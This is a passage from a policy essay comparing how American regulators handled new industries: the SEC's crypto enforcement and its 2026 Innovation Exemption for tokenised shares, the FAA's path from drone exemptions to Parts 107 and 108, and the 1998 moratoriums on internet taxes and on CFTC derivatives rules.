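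The SEC had tried to adapt one rule. In 2022 it proposed a broader definition of "exchange", and in April 2023 it explained how this might cover decentralised trading, in which software matches or prices trades without a company in the middle. Peirce (2023) objected that the standards were "confusing and unworkable". The law defines an exchange as an organisation, association or "group of persons", and she argued that the SEC could not say who belonged to the group when the venue was software. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

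Judges mostly agreed with the SEC about start-ups that sold tokens to raise money. The SEC won cases against the messaging companies Telegram and Kik in 2020 and against the video platform LBRY in 2022. The judges in the Kik and LBRY cases rejected the companies' argument that they had lacked fair notice.

Judges disagreed about whether selling tokens on exchanges broke securities law. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that the payments company Ripple had broken the law by selling its XRP token directly to institutions, but not by selling it anonymously on exchanges, where buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple. Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York courthouse, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs. In March 2024 a third judge there, Katherine Polk Failla, let most of the case against Coinbase proceed. She found that the SEC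 was applying a familiar test to a new product, but in January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to appeal immediately, partly because judges were ruling differently.

The industry's complaint about "regulation by enforcement" was therefore weak for start-ups that sold tokens to investors to fund their own projects, because they could learn a good deal from the early decisions. It was strong for exchanges, which faced conflicting rulings on their central question and had no form of registration that clearly fitted a business trading both securities and other assets.

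On 13 January 2025, the Third Circuit found the SEC's explanation for refusing the petition inadequate and ordered it to give a fuller one, but declined to order it to write rules. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that suing companies without telling them how to comply raised constitutional concerns about fair notice. A refusal to write a rule is somewhat easier to challenge than a refusal to enforce one, the issue in *Heckler v. Chaney*, because the agency must give adequate reasons for not writing the rule. However, a successful challenger may get only a fuller explanation.

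### The cases the SEC dropped

A week later the administration changed. On 21 January 2025 the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a crypto task force under Peirce to develop clearer rules. In February the SEC asked a judge to pause its case against Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, saying the task force's work might help resolve it. The SEC also asked for a pause in its case against the entrepreneur Justin Sun, and then began to drop cases altogether.

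| Firm | Main allegations | Outcome in 2025 | Reason the SEC gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Operating an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency | Dropped in February | Dismissal would help the SEC reform its approach to crypto; it took no view on the merits |
| Kraken | Similar, plus mixing customers' money with its own | Dropped in March | As for Coinbase |
| Consensys | Acting as an unregistered broker through its MetaMask wallet software | Dropped in March | As for Coinbase |
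| Cumberland DRW | Dealing in crypto securities without registering | Dropped in March | As for Coinbase |
| Binance | Running an unregistered exchange and misleading customers about its controls | Paused in February, dropped in May | The SEC's discretion, as a matter of policy |

The SEC also closed investigations of several other firms, including Uniswap Labs, which develops decentralised trading software, and the crypto arm of the broker Robinhood. Ripple and the SEC ended their appeals in August 2025. They had agreed to reduce Ripple's $125 million penalty to $50 million, but Torres refused to approve the change, so the full penalty stood.

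The five firms in the table paid no penalty and accepted no conditions in exchange for the dismissals. They did not have to send the SEC trading data or keep customers' assets separate while it wrote the rules. The dismissals were permanent, so a later commission cannot bring the same claims. A pause like the one in the Binance case would have spared the firms litigation for a time and preserved the SEC's bargaining power. Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democratic commissioner, objected in May 2025 that the SEC was dismantling its crypto enforcement programme at investors' expense.

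Another drawback of dropping the Coinbase case was that it ended the company's appeal. Coinbase had won permission to ask a federal appeals court whether resales on an exchange can be investment contracts. A ruling would have bound the New York judges who disagreed on that question, and no SEC chairman, whatever his view of the industry, could have withdrawn it.

### A proposed rule and a failed bill

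For about a year the new leadership relied mainly on interpretations and staff guidance. PYMNTS's *SEC Tees Up New Crypto Regulations as Clarity Act Continues to Languish* (2026) describes the most important of these, which the commissioners themselves issued in March 2026. That document treated a crypto asset as separate from an investment contract involving it, just as an orange grove is not itself a security even if someone sells it as part of one. It also covered mining and staking, two ways of earning tokens by helping to run a blockchain, and airdrops, in which a project gives tokens away.

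The SEC can issue and withdraw guidance quickly. On 18 August 2026 it began the slower process of making a rule by proposing Regulation Crypto Assets. Randall (2026), in *Atkins*, reports that the proposal contains two exemptions from registration and a safe harbour from classification as a security. Projects could raise money under set conditions and might eventually leave the SEC's jurisdiction. Peirce's plan had the same purpose six and a half years earlier. Alois (2026), in *Regulation Crypto Assets*, noted that federal law would also displace state law under the proposal. The SEC had scheduled a public meeting on the proposal for 14 August, but cancelled it and published the text without holding one.

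Congress could have settled more by passing the CLARITY Act, which would have divided responsibility for crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The House of Representatives passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. Morrison Foerster's *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation* (2026) recounts how the bill stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when a procedural motion got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, with 50 against. The sponsors had added more than 120 amendments on subjects such as ethics and enforcement by state attorneys general. The bill's lead sponsor, Cynthia Lummis, declared the effort "over", though it remains on the Senate's calendar.

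Paul Atkins, SEC chairman since April 2025, said the day before the vote that the agency would carry on whether or not the bill passed. Two days after the vote, the SEC issued what he had long called the Innovation Exemption.

### The Innovation Exemption

The exemption concerns tokenised shares, which are ordinary company shares in the form of blockchain tokens. According to the SEC Investor Advisory Committee's *Recommendation of the Investor Advisory Committee Regarding the Tokenization of Equity Securities*, brokers and two central institutions now keep the databases that record who owns American shares, in a market that trades more than $1.9 trillion a day. Tokens could make those databases unnecessary.

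A tokenised share is almost certainly a security, but the usual exchange rules are hard to apply to many blockchain venues. Those rules are designed for markets where buyers and sellers post competing offers, and these venues have no list of offers to protect. They use an automated market maker, a program that sets the price from the contents of a pool of assets. One common formula keeps the product of the two quantities in the pool constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokenised shares and $100,000 in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars. The starting price is $100 a share and the product is 100 million. If someone takes out 10 shares, 990 remain, so the pool must end up with about $101,010. The buyer pays about $1,010, or $101 a share, and the next buyer faces a price of about $102.

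WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) explains that the SEC used a statutory power to grant exemptions. For five years, qualifying venues do not have to register as exchanges, and certain firms that supply their own tokenised shares to the pools do not have to register as dealers. A token must carry the same rights as the underlying share, including votes and dividends, so products that merely track a share's price do not qualify. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) lists the other main conditions:

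- A venue can offer only a limited number of stocks and trade a limited volume of each, with different limits for two tiers of stock.
- It must publish data on trades and on its pools in machine-readable form, shortly after the trades happen.
- If an unaffiliated third party creates the token, the company that issued the underlying share must receive notice and can object to trading on that venue.
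- Trading must stop whenever the share's main exchange halts it.
- The venue cannot lend customers money to buy tokenised shares.
- It must announce its plans before opening, admit only approved participants, run on public and auditable code, and keep records for the SEC.

The laws against fraud and manipulation still apply. These terms are far better for the public than those of the 2025 dismissals. The volume limits should limit the damage from a failure, and the SEC, outside researchers and rival firms will all have access to the trading data. The company can also object, which gives some say to a party that never asked for the experiment and is unusual in a grant of forbearance.

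Atkins presented the order as a bridge to permanent rules. Uyeda compared it to earlier exemptions that had allowed new products such as money market funds and exchange-traded funds to develop. His comparison supports experimenting, but it does not show that a permanent rule will follow quickly. The first American exchange-traded fund began trading in 1993 under an individual exemption, and the SEC did not adopt a general rule for such funds until 2019. In the meantime, each new sponsor generally had to seek its own exemption. The 2026 order is fairer because any venue that meets the conditions can use it.

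### The first objections

Established financial firms had opposed such relief for more than a year. In June 2025 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, banks and asset managers, urged the SEC to reject firms' requests for quick permission to offer tokenised shares and to invite public comment instead (SIFMA, 2025). In a later letter, *Regarding Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws*, SIFMA warned that results from a small, controlled trial may not hold in a market with heavy trading, and asked for a smooth transition from any exemption to permanent rules. The World Federation of Exchanges accepted exemptions in principle in *The WFE recommends standards for any SEC exemptive relief around tokenisation* (2025), but feared that crypto firms would use broad ones to escape their statutory duties.

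These groups' members could lose business to the new venues, so they had reason to prefer a slow process. Their point about scale is still good, and the volume limits partly address it.

The SEC issued the exemption, put it into effect and asked for comments on it all on the same day. On 19 October, SIFMA complained in *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026) that several venues had already given notice and might open within 30 days. It argued that with a five-year term, "early design choices will shape market practice" long before a permanent rule exists. The industry's critics usually make this entrenchment argument against it. SIFMA also asked how the volume limits would work across several venues. If each venue has its own allowance, the total could grow with every new entrant.

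The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) was more supportive, welcoming the SEC's commitment to innovation, but it said that formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment, was "critical" before any part of the programme became permanent. It also wanted public companies to have an important role in deciding whether their shares could trade in this way.

OKXICE, a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, filed in early October to trade more than 60 tokenised stocks around the clock (Grigera Naón, 2026, *NYSE owner and crypto exchange OKX seek SEC clearance*). By 28 October more than 20 companies had used their existing role to object, according to Graham (2026, *The SEC’s innovation exemption is facing its first test*). A notice on 3 November listed 59 companies.

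However, each objection blocks only one third party's token on one venue, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Order Limits OKXICE Objections to Specific Third-Party Stock Tokens* (2026). A company that wants to stay out may have to object again each time another venue gives notice, and its silence counts as permission. SIFMA wants trading to require the company's express consent, or at least a single opt-out that covers every venue. The SEC would have to amend the order to provide either.

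Issuer-approved tokens avoid the dispute. Basar (2026), in *First TSV Trade Provides Template*, reported on 4 December that the first trade on one of the new venues was in shares of Canton Strategic Holdings. Basar described the trade as a way for public companies to put shares on a blockchain and keep control. The same month, Atkins said that staff should move to formal rulemaking on tokenised securities in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). If they do, the SEC will have drafted the rule before most of the evidence from the five-year trial arrives, unless it waits for the data. It could also revise the rule later.

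### Did enforcement delay the rules?

The SEC had avoided writing special rules for token sales since at least 2017, when it warned in a report on a project called The DAO that tokens could be securities. The lawsuits against the large exchanges came well after that, under a later chairman, so they cannot explain the whole delay. The agency could also have written rules while it sued, because different divisions handle litigation and rulemaking. Canada's privacy commissioners wrote guidance on generative AI while they were investigating OpenAI.

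The lawsuits probably made rules less likely after 2022. SEC lawyers were telling judges that existing law already fitted crypto exchanges, and a proposal for a special registration regime would have been awkward to explain in court. Enforcement also let Gensler apply his view of the law without submitting it to public comment. But the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that he did not want new rules and would not have written them even if the SEC had sued nobody.

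It is even harder to show that the dismissals sped up the rules. Almost 18 months passed between the end of the Coinbase case and the proposal of Regulation Crypto Assets. The election brought in commissioners who wanted to drop the cases and write new rules, so the dismissals and the rules would have come close together even if the dismissals had no effect on the rules. The SEC said that dismissal would help it reform its approach, but did not explain why it could not draft a rule while the Coinbase appeal continued. The appeal might have clarified how far the SEC's jurisdiction extended.

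### What investors lost

The largest losses do not clearly support either side's argument. Terraform's tokens collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion in market value. FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, failed that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. American forbearance did not cause these failures, since both companies ran their main operations abroad. The SEC was also pursuing crypto firms at the time, and its enforcement did not prevent the losses.

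More recent figures need similar care. SIFMA's *Tokenized Securities Markets Require Strong Investor Protections, Not Broad Exemptive Relief* cites a crash on 10 October 2025 that reportedly erased more than $660 billion in value within hours. That figure measures the fall in market prices, which was much larger than what investors lost by selling, and nothing ties the crash to the cases the SEC had dropped. The FBI received reports of $9.3 billion in crypto-related losses in 2024, up from $5.6 billion the year before, but many of these losses came from scams whose operators would not have registered under any rule.

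The FTX case suggests that the rule that mattered most was one requiring exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. FTX's customers lost access to their money because the exchange had let an affiliated trading firm use it, which such a rule is meant to prevent. The SEC's August proposal deals mainly with how projects raise money. The CLARITY Act, as the House passed it, would have required crypto exchanges to register with a federal regulator and keep customers' assets separate. Its failure left Coinbase's original question about how an exchange should register largely unanswered.

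## Commercial drones in the United States

Unlike American cryptocurrency exchanges, which kept trading while they asked for rules, companies that wanted to fly drones commercially had to wait, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered commercial drone flights illegal unless it had approved them. Delay therefore hurt the companies, and many pressed the FAA to write rules faster.

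The FAA's policy notice *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) barred anyone from flying a drone in American airspace without specific authority, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007). The aviation news site AVweb described three ways to get permission. Government bodies could apply for individual authorisations, and had received more than 50 in two years. Companies needed experimental certificates, which suited testing better than paid work. Hobbyists could follow the FAA's guidelines for model aircraft, but only for sport.

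The FAA already knew this was unsatisfactory. As domain-b's *New FAA policy note may usher in new regulatory environment* (2007) reported, the agency was reviewing whether to create a category for small drones that stay within their operator's sight. It adopted a rule along those lines nine years later.

### Pirker and the definition of an aircraft

The ban came from laws that assumed a pilot on board. An aircraft needed a certificate of airworthiness, its pilot needed a licence, and a 1968 regulation required the pilot to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explained that a pilot could meet this last duty only with a view from inside the aircraft, so no small drone could comply. The licence was also a poor fit, because a commercial pilot needed 250 hours of flight time, little of which was useful for controlling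 a drone from the ground.

Raphael Pirker, a photographer, challenged the FAA's authority after it fined him $10,000 for flying a drone recklessly while filming at the University of Virginia. In March 2014 an administrative judge threw out the fine because the FAA had only policy statements, not a binding rule, for model aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals in such cases, unanimously reversed the judge's decision that November. It held that drones are aircraft under federal law, which defines the term to include almost any device made or used for flying.

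Pirker's argument that he lacked fair notice was reasonable, since the FAA had governed a new industry for seven years through a policy notice. But if he had won on appeal, the FAA would have struggled to require anyone to ask permission. Kenya's central bank was in roughly that position when it let M-Pesa launch on the basis of a short letter.

### The Section 333 exemptions

In 2012 Congress ordered a rule for small drones. Section 333 of the same act told the government to decide whether some low-risk flights could begin before the rule was ready. The FAA called the exemptions it granted under this section "an interim policy that bridges the gap".

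An applicant had to show that its flights would not endanger other aircraft or the public, or threaten national security. Officials considered the drone's size, weight, speed and capabilities, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the pilot would keep it in sight. They could excuse the drone from airworthiness certification, but Section 333 did not let them excuse the pilot from holding a licence. Even the least demanding licence required 20 hours in a manned aircraft. An applicant also needed a separate authorisation to use the airspace.

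The first six exemptions went to Astraeus Aerial and five other companies, mostly in aerial filming. According to Bell's *A New Regime* (2016), an exemption typically lasted two years and required the operator to keep the drone 500 feet from any uninvolved person who was not under shelter, and to get consent to fly over someone else's property.

By 9 April 2015 the FAA had granted 137 exemptions and was adding 15 to 20 a week, according to DroneLife. One went to Amazon, which received permission on 8 April to test delivery drones. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually listed 5,541. Demand grew faster, and in June 2016 more than 7,000 petitions and requests for amendments were waiting. The FAA had become much quicker by then, but at its April 2015 rate of up to 20 a week, it would have needed almost seven years to clear them. Individual review could not keep up with demand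 for a product that anyone could buy in a shop.

### Who benefited from case-by-case permission

About 40 commenters on the proposed rule complained that the existing system was slow, cumbersome and inefficient. The law firm Perkins Coie (2016) called it "cumbersome and largely ad-hoc". Critics of case-by-case permission also argue that it favours firms that have lawyers who know how to write a petition and the money to wait for an answer.

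The list of grants only partly supports this criticism. Many holders were individuals or very small businesses, such as Hagood Photography and Wade Perkins, who photographed real estate. But the list leaves out everyone who gave up or never applied, and it does not show how many small applicants paid someone to write their petition. The pilot's licence was probably a greater obstacle for small applicants than the paperwork, because flying lessons were expensive and even successful petitioners needed them.

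The FAA treated the advantage to early applicants as a benefit of the scheme. It told companies that a legal way to fly would give them "a competitive advantage in the UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] marketplace" and so discourage illegal flights. The US consumer finance regulator came to see a similar advantage as a flaw in its no-action letters. The FAA's approach was easier to defend because any company could apply on similar terms, although the backlog made those terms less equal in practice.

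The 2012 act barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that people flew purely for recreation under a national organisation's safety guidelines. A hobbyist could therefore photograph a house without asking the FAA, while an estate agent needed an exemption to take the same photograph with the same drone. The requirement to ask first depended on whether a small drone's flight had a business purpose, which was a poor guide to its danger. The FAA itself acknowledged that a recreational purpose does not make a flight safer.

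### What Part 107 kept and dropped

The FAA proposed a general rule in February 2015 and issued it on 21 June 2016 as Part 107 of its regulations. It took effect that August. The rule applied to drones under 55 pounds that flew no higher than 400 feet in most places and no faster than 100 miles an hour. Companies that followed it no longer needed an exemption.

| Subject | Typical exemption | Part 107 |
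|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Licence for manned aircraft | Knowledge test and security check, at a cost of about $150 |
| Line of sight | Required | Required, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| Uninvolved people | 500 feet away, unless sheltered | No flight over them unless sheltered, but no minimum distance |
| Other people's property | Consent required | No consent required |
| Flying over actors on a closed film set | Some exemptions allowed it | Waiver required |
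| Duration | Usually two years | No expiry date |

The rule left the conditions for flights mostly unchanged, and lawyers at first saw little difference from the exemptions. A summary on JD Supra (2016) said the rule "largely tracks" the exemptions' conditions, and Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) found "little liberalization" in how companies could fly. But the rule greatly widened the range of people who could fly commercially, since someone like a wedding photographer could now qualify by studying for a test.

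The FAA said that it had drawn on comments and on its "experience with the certification, exemption, and COA process" (a COA is the airspace authorisation). But the exemptions can have had only a limited influence, because the FAA had granted fewer than 137 of them when it published its proposal in February 2015. That proposal already included the knowledge test, the line-of-sight limit and the end of airworthiness certification for small drones. Later experience may have reassured officials that their plan was safe.

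The FAA also collected information from the exemptions but seems to have learned less from it than it could have. When ski resorts and other industries asked for special treatment because they flew in remote places, the FAA replied that it still lacked the data to judge each industry's precautions. Its forecasts of the rule's five-year net benefit still ranged from $733 million to $9 billion, because two estimates of future drone sales differed so widely.

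Evidence on safety is thin too. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the NTSB opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024. Five involved a mid-air collision between a drone and a manned aircraft. These small numbers cover investigations rather than all incidents, and they do not separate exempted companies from hobbyists or people flying illegally. The GAO also does not compare them with the number of flights, so they do not provide an accident rate for the exemption period. Part 107 required pilots to report serious injuries, and property damage of at least $500, within ten days.

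Part 107 was still a good rule by most standards. Operators could tell what it required, and its main limits addressed the two dangers the FAA had identified, collisions and loss of control. Companies with exemptions could use them until they expired, but the FAA expected to renew few exemptions for operations that Part 107 covered, so early applicants did not keep a permanent privilege.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

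Part 107 let companies carry goods for pay, but the pilot or an observer had to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. This ruled out most delivery services. Amazon had objected in its comments that leaving longer flights to a future rule would delay their benefits.

The FAA responded by adding waivers. An operator could ask to be excused from particular limits if it showed the flight would be safe, and the FAA could attach conditions. The agency described waivers as a "bridging mechanism" for new technology until further rules were ready, much as it had described the exemptions.

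By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Officials told the GAO that the waivers took a lot of work because no standards existed for the equipment used in place of the pilot's eyesight, so they had to assess each application separately.

Most waivers relied on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions to receivers on the drone or on the ground. Drone companies told the GAO that this gives them enough warning to change course when the other aircraft is broadcasting. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly at low altitude without ADS-B, and certain military and police flights can switch it off. The FAA generally bars drones from broadcasting their own positions this way because it fears that large numbers of them would overload the frequency.

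Other sensors can detect a silent aircraft, but each has drawbacks. Cameras may confuse planes with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar covers only a limited area. Extra equipment also makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. Pilots' groups told the GAO that combining ADS-B with a second sensor would be safest. Transport department officials said that ADS-B alone was not a reliable way to avoid collisions, even though most of the FAA's waivers depended on it. Those waivers came with other conditions, and many of the flights may have taken place where silent aircraft were rare, but the FAA granted the waivers before there was a general way to avoid such aircraft.

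The FAA also ran a pilot programme that tested drones in shared airspace from 2017 to 2020, according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A later programme, BEYOND, ended in 2025. Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, reported that a second phase would examine flights at airports and across borders.

### Part 108 and the right of way

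In June 2021 the FAA set up a committee on drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Its members included Amazon Prime Air and Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent. The committee made about 70 recommendations in March 2022. In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to propose a rule for these flights by 16 September and to finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA missed the September deadline. A presidential order in June 2025 set new deadlines of 6 July 2025 for the proposal and 1 February 2026 for the final rule, and the FAA missed both.

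The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. Instead of needing a waiver for each kind of flight, companies would obtain a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for larger or riskier operations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company, which would have to train its staff and appoint a supervisor for its flights.

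Evidence from waivers did influence the proposal. Delivery companies near Dallas had been sharing flight plans to keep their drones apart, often under waivers, and the FAA wrote in the proposal that the industry could effectively govern many parts of such a system itself. The FAA drew on this experience more directly than on anything it cited from the exemptions. But its conclusion was generous, because the companies at this site knew the regulator was watching and stood to benefit from a rule.

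The main dispute is over right of way. Under Part 107, drones yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would still yield to manned aircraft that broadcast their position, but in many places those that don't broadcast it would have to yield to drones. There would be exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

*Beyond Line of Sight*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, points out a related weakness in the proposal. Drones would have to detect silent aircraft only in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Population density is a sensible measure of how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to the chance of meeting another aircraft. A crop duster, for example, flies low over empty fields. A drone there might have no means of detecting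 the plane, and the plane's pilot would have to give way to a drone that is very hard to see.

The FAA responds that any pilot could keep the right of way by carrying a cheap portable transmitter. In its 2024 tests of such devices, the signal weakened depending on the aircraft's structure and where the pilot mounted the device. The FAA had also written standards for an earlier low-cost beacon, but no manufacturer produced it, partly because of development costs. If the proposal takes effect before pilots can buy a device that works, they would give up the protection of having the right of way in exchange for a device that may not become available.

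The FAA reopened comments on this question in January 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported that more than half of roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal were about the right of way. The agency sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Its statutory deadline is 7 December 2026.

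### Why the second rule took longer

Part 107 arrived less than two years after the first exemptions, while companies have flown drones beyond their pilots' sight on waivers for a decade. This comparison favors the exemptions because they came late in the FAA's work on the first rule, when the proposal was almost ready. The FAA was considering a rule for small drones in 2007 and says it had been working to bring them into the national airspace since 2008, so Part 107 took eight or nine years in all. The waivers began five years before the FAA convened a committee on a rule for those flights.

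Part 107 was also much easier to write. A pilot who can see the drone can usually steer it away from other aircraft, so the FAA did not need to set sensor standards. It started with the least risky flights for this reason. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations had wanted a system for every kind of drone, including ones as large as airliners. If the FAA had agreed, photographers and bridge inspectors might still be applying for exemptions.

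Part 107 made drones yield to all other aircraft, so pilots of manned aircraft, who are well organised, lost little. The second rule, Part 108, would also require many of these pilots either to carry a transmitter or to give way to drones. More sensor data cannot settle whether pilots or drone operators should bear that burden.

Deadlines had a limited effect on the FAA's drone rules. In its comments on the proposed Part 107, a research centre at George Washington University urged the FAA to set regular deadlines for further rules, but the final rule set none. Congress and the president later imposed dates, and the FAA missed three of them. The pressure probably helped, though, since the later proposal had not appeared in the three years after the committee reported but came out two months after the presidential order.

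Waivers may also have slowed the work by taking up resources the FAA needed to write standards that would make case-by-case reviews unnecessary. FAA officials told the GAO that they had limited resources for planning how drones and other aircraft would eventually communicate, and had concentrated them on Part 108 and on approving waivers. The GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and technical milestones for that planning, and the transport department agreed.

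### The price of asking first

Needing permission gave companies a strong reason to want rules. Google warned the FAA in its comments that a long delay would greatly reduce the value of Part 107, and the companies on the 2021 committee helped design a replacement for the waivers they used. The National Business Aviation Association said that waivers and exemptions are sometimes necessary in young industries but "never a long-term solution" (NBAA, 2025). Clearview AI and California's advertisers, whose products were already on the market, instead asked regulators for more time.

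The delay also hurt the public. After Hurricane Helene cut off communities in North Carolina in 2024, emergency workers used drones to find survivors and passable roads. CSIS argues that the line-of-sight rule hampered many of the most useful flights, such as long surveys of flooded highways. Nobody has weighed such losses against the collisions the rule may have prevented, and doing so would be hard because so little safety data exists.

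A permission requirement also restrains only people willing to ask. The National Football League counted more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums during the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017. Only a few federal agencies could legally jam or disable such drones until Congress widened that power in the defence act for 2026.

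## Two American moratoriums of 1998: internet taxes and derivatives

In October 1998 the US Congress included two moratoriums in the same spending act, Public Law 105-277. One barred states and cities for three years from imposing certain taxes on the internet. The other barred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, for about five months from writing new rules for many privately traded derivatives. Supporters of each moratorium wanted time for a study. The act ran to roughly 4,000 pages, with the tax ban almost halfway through, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Bill Prevents Internet Taxes* (1999).

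### Three years without new internet taxes

In 1998 most Americans who used the internet at home paid a monthly fee to a company such as America Online, and ten states and the District of Columbia charged sales tax on that fee. The sponsors of the ban, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Chris Cox, counted more than 30,000 jurisdictions that might tax some part of internet commerce. Internet companies worried about the taxes and the expense of complying with so many of them, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998).

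The Internet Tax Freedom Act banned new taxes on internet access and "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce, such as a special tax on online sales. States that already taxed access could continue. The Congressional Record's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) shows senators arguing over how long the ban should last. Bob Kerrey defended a two-year limit by pointing out that Congress had allowed 15 months for work on restructuring the Internal Revenue Service and 18 months for a commission on Medicare. John McCain wanted four years, and Congress settled on three.

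The act also set up a 19-member commission to study taxes on sales across state lines. The commission could make a formal recommendation only if two-thirds of its members agreed, and they did not reach that majority on the main questions. An encyclopedia entry, *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, lists the commission's "non-official" recommendations, which included a permanent ban on access taxes and simpler state sales taxes.

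The moratorium did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales tax, so it did not cause the losses in sales tax that states had on online purchases before 2018. Those losses arose because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that states could not make a seller collect the tax unless it had a physical presence in the state. Buyers were supposed to pay the tax themselves but seldom did. Noto (1998), in *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, explained that the commission was to examine this problem for both mail-order and internet sales. The Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018).

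### Renewal until 2016

Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004, 2007 and 2014 and removed its end date on 24 February 2016, according to the amendments listed in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023). It twice let the ban lapse, for five weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, but made the 2004 renewal retroactive. Opposition was weak by then, and the Senate approved its version of that renewal by 93 votes to 3.

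The expiry dates were still useful because they let Congress review the ban's effects as technology and state finances changed (Maguire and Noto, *Internet Taxation*, 2005). In 2004, for example, Congress extended the ban to some high-speed connections over telephone lines, which states had been taxing as telecommunications, and made clear that the ban did not cover internet phone calls.

Early estimates of lost revenue were small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that ending the older access taxes that the act had allowed to continue would cost states and cities $80 million to $120 million a year. It put the loss from banning taxes on high-speed telephone connections at $40 million in 2003, rising to $80 million a year by 2008.

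These figures mainly cover taxes that states were already collecting, so they leave out what other states might have raised without the ban. At a 7% rate, a household paying $45 a month for a cable connection would have owed $37.80 a year in tax. If 100 million households each paid that much tax, states and cities would collect almost $3.8 billion a year. But many states might never have imposed the tax. Connecticut, Iowa, Tennessee and the District of Columbia had dropped theirs by late 2004, although the act let them keep it.

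The ban probably did little to bring people online. A 7% tax would have added $1.54 a month to a $22 dial-up subscription, which would have discouraged only households that could barely afford the service or barely wanted it. Congress did not order a comparison of high-speed internet use in states with and without access taxes until 2004, six years after the ban began.

### Brooksley Born's questions

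A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. In a common type, the interest-rate swap, a company that has borrowed at a variable rate pays a dealer a fixed rate and receives a variable one. If rates rise, the dealer's payments cover the company's extra interest. Parties can trade standard derivatives on an exchange or negotiate contracts privately, which is called trading "over the counter".

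American law required futures, a type of derivative, to trade on an exchange unless they were exempt. Private swaps were so similar to futures that a court might have declared a swap illegal and let the losing side refuse to pay. In 1993 the CFTC removed most of this risk by exempting swaps that met four conditions. Only institutions and wealthy individuals could take part, the terms could not be standardised, each side had to consider whether the other could pay, and the swaps could not be traded on anything resembling an exchange.

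By 1998 the market had grown and many contracts were becoming standardised. On 7 May the CFTC, under its chairperson Brooksley Born, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a paper asking whether the exemption still made sense. The CFTC sought comment on subjects including capital, record-keeping, reporting and sales practices. It proposed no rules, and said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might loosen the exemption's conditions. Any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

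The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all objected. They feared that merely asking the questions would cast doubt on existing contracts by implying that swaps might be futures. A lawmaker made the same argument at a House hearing in July. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body for dealers, said that the CFTC lacked jurisdiction to decide whether to regulate swaps and that the decision belonged to Congress (SIA (1998)).

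Their worry about legality was reasonable for some contracts. The CFTC had no power to exempt swaps based on share prices from a separate ban on certain futures, so only Congress could fully protect those swaps. There is less evidence that the paper disrupted the market. One participant at a 1999 discussion said that clients had flooded his firm with calls about whether their contracts were enforceable, according to GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). But Brooksley Born told senators that her staff had found no harm to trading and that officials from the other three agencies could not cite any (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

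### A pause for one agency

The U.S. Treasury, rather than a single firm, proposed the moratorium, although dealers also wanted Congress to take over the question. The Treasury's *Section-by-Section Analysis* said the aim was to "maintain the status quo" during a one-year study by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

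Born argued that the proposal would not preserve the status quo, because it restricted only her agency and left the SEC free to finish its own rules for derivatives dealers. The working group had no staff or budget, and four months earlier it had declined to do a narrower study of derivatives sales practices. Officials from the other three agencies, who were proposing the new study, had already testified that the CFTC should lose its authority over this market.

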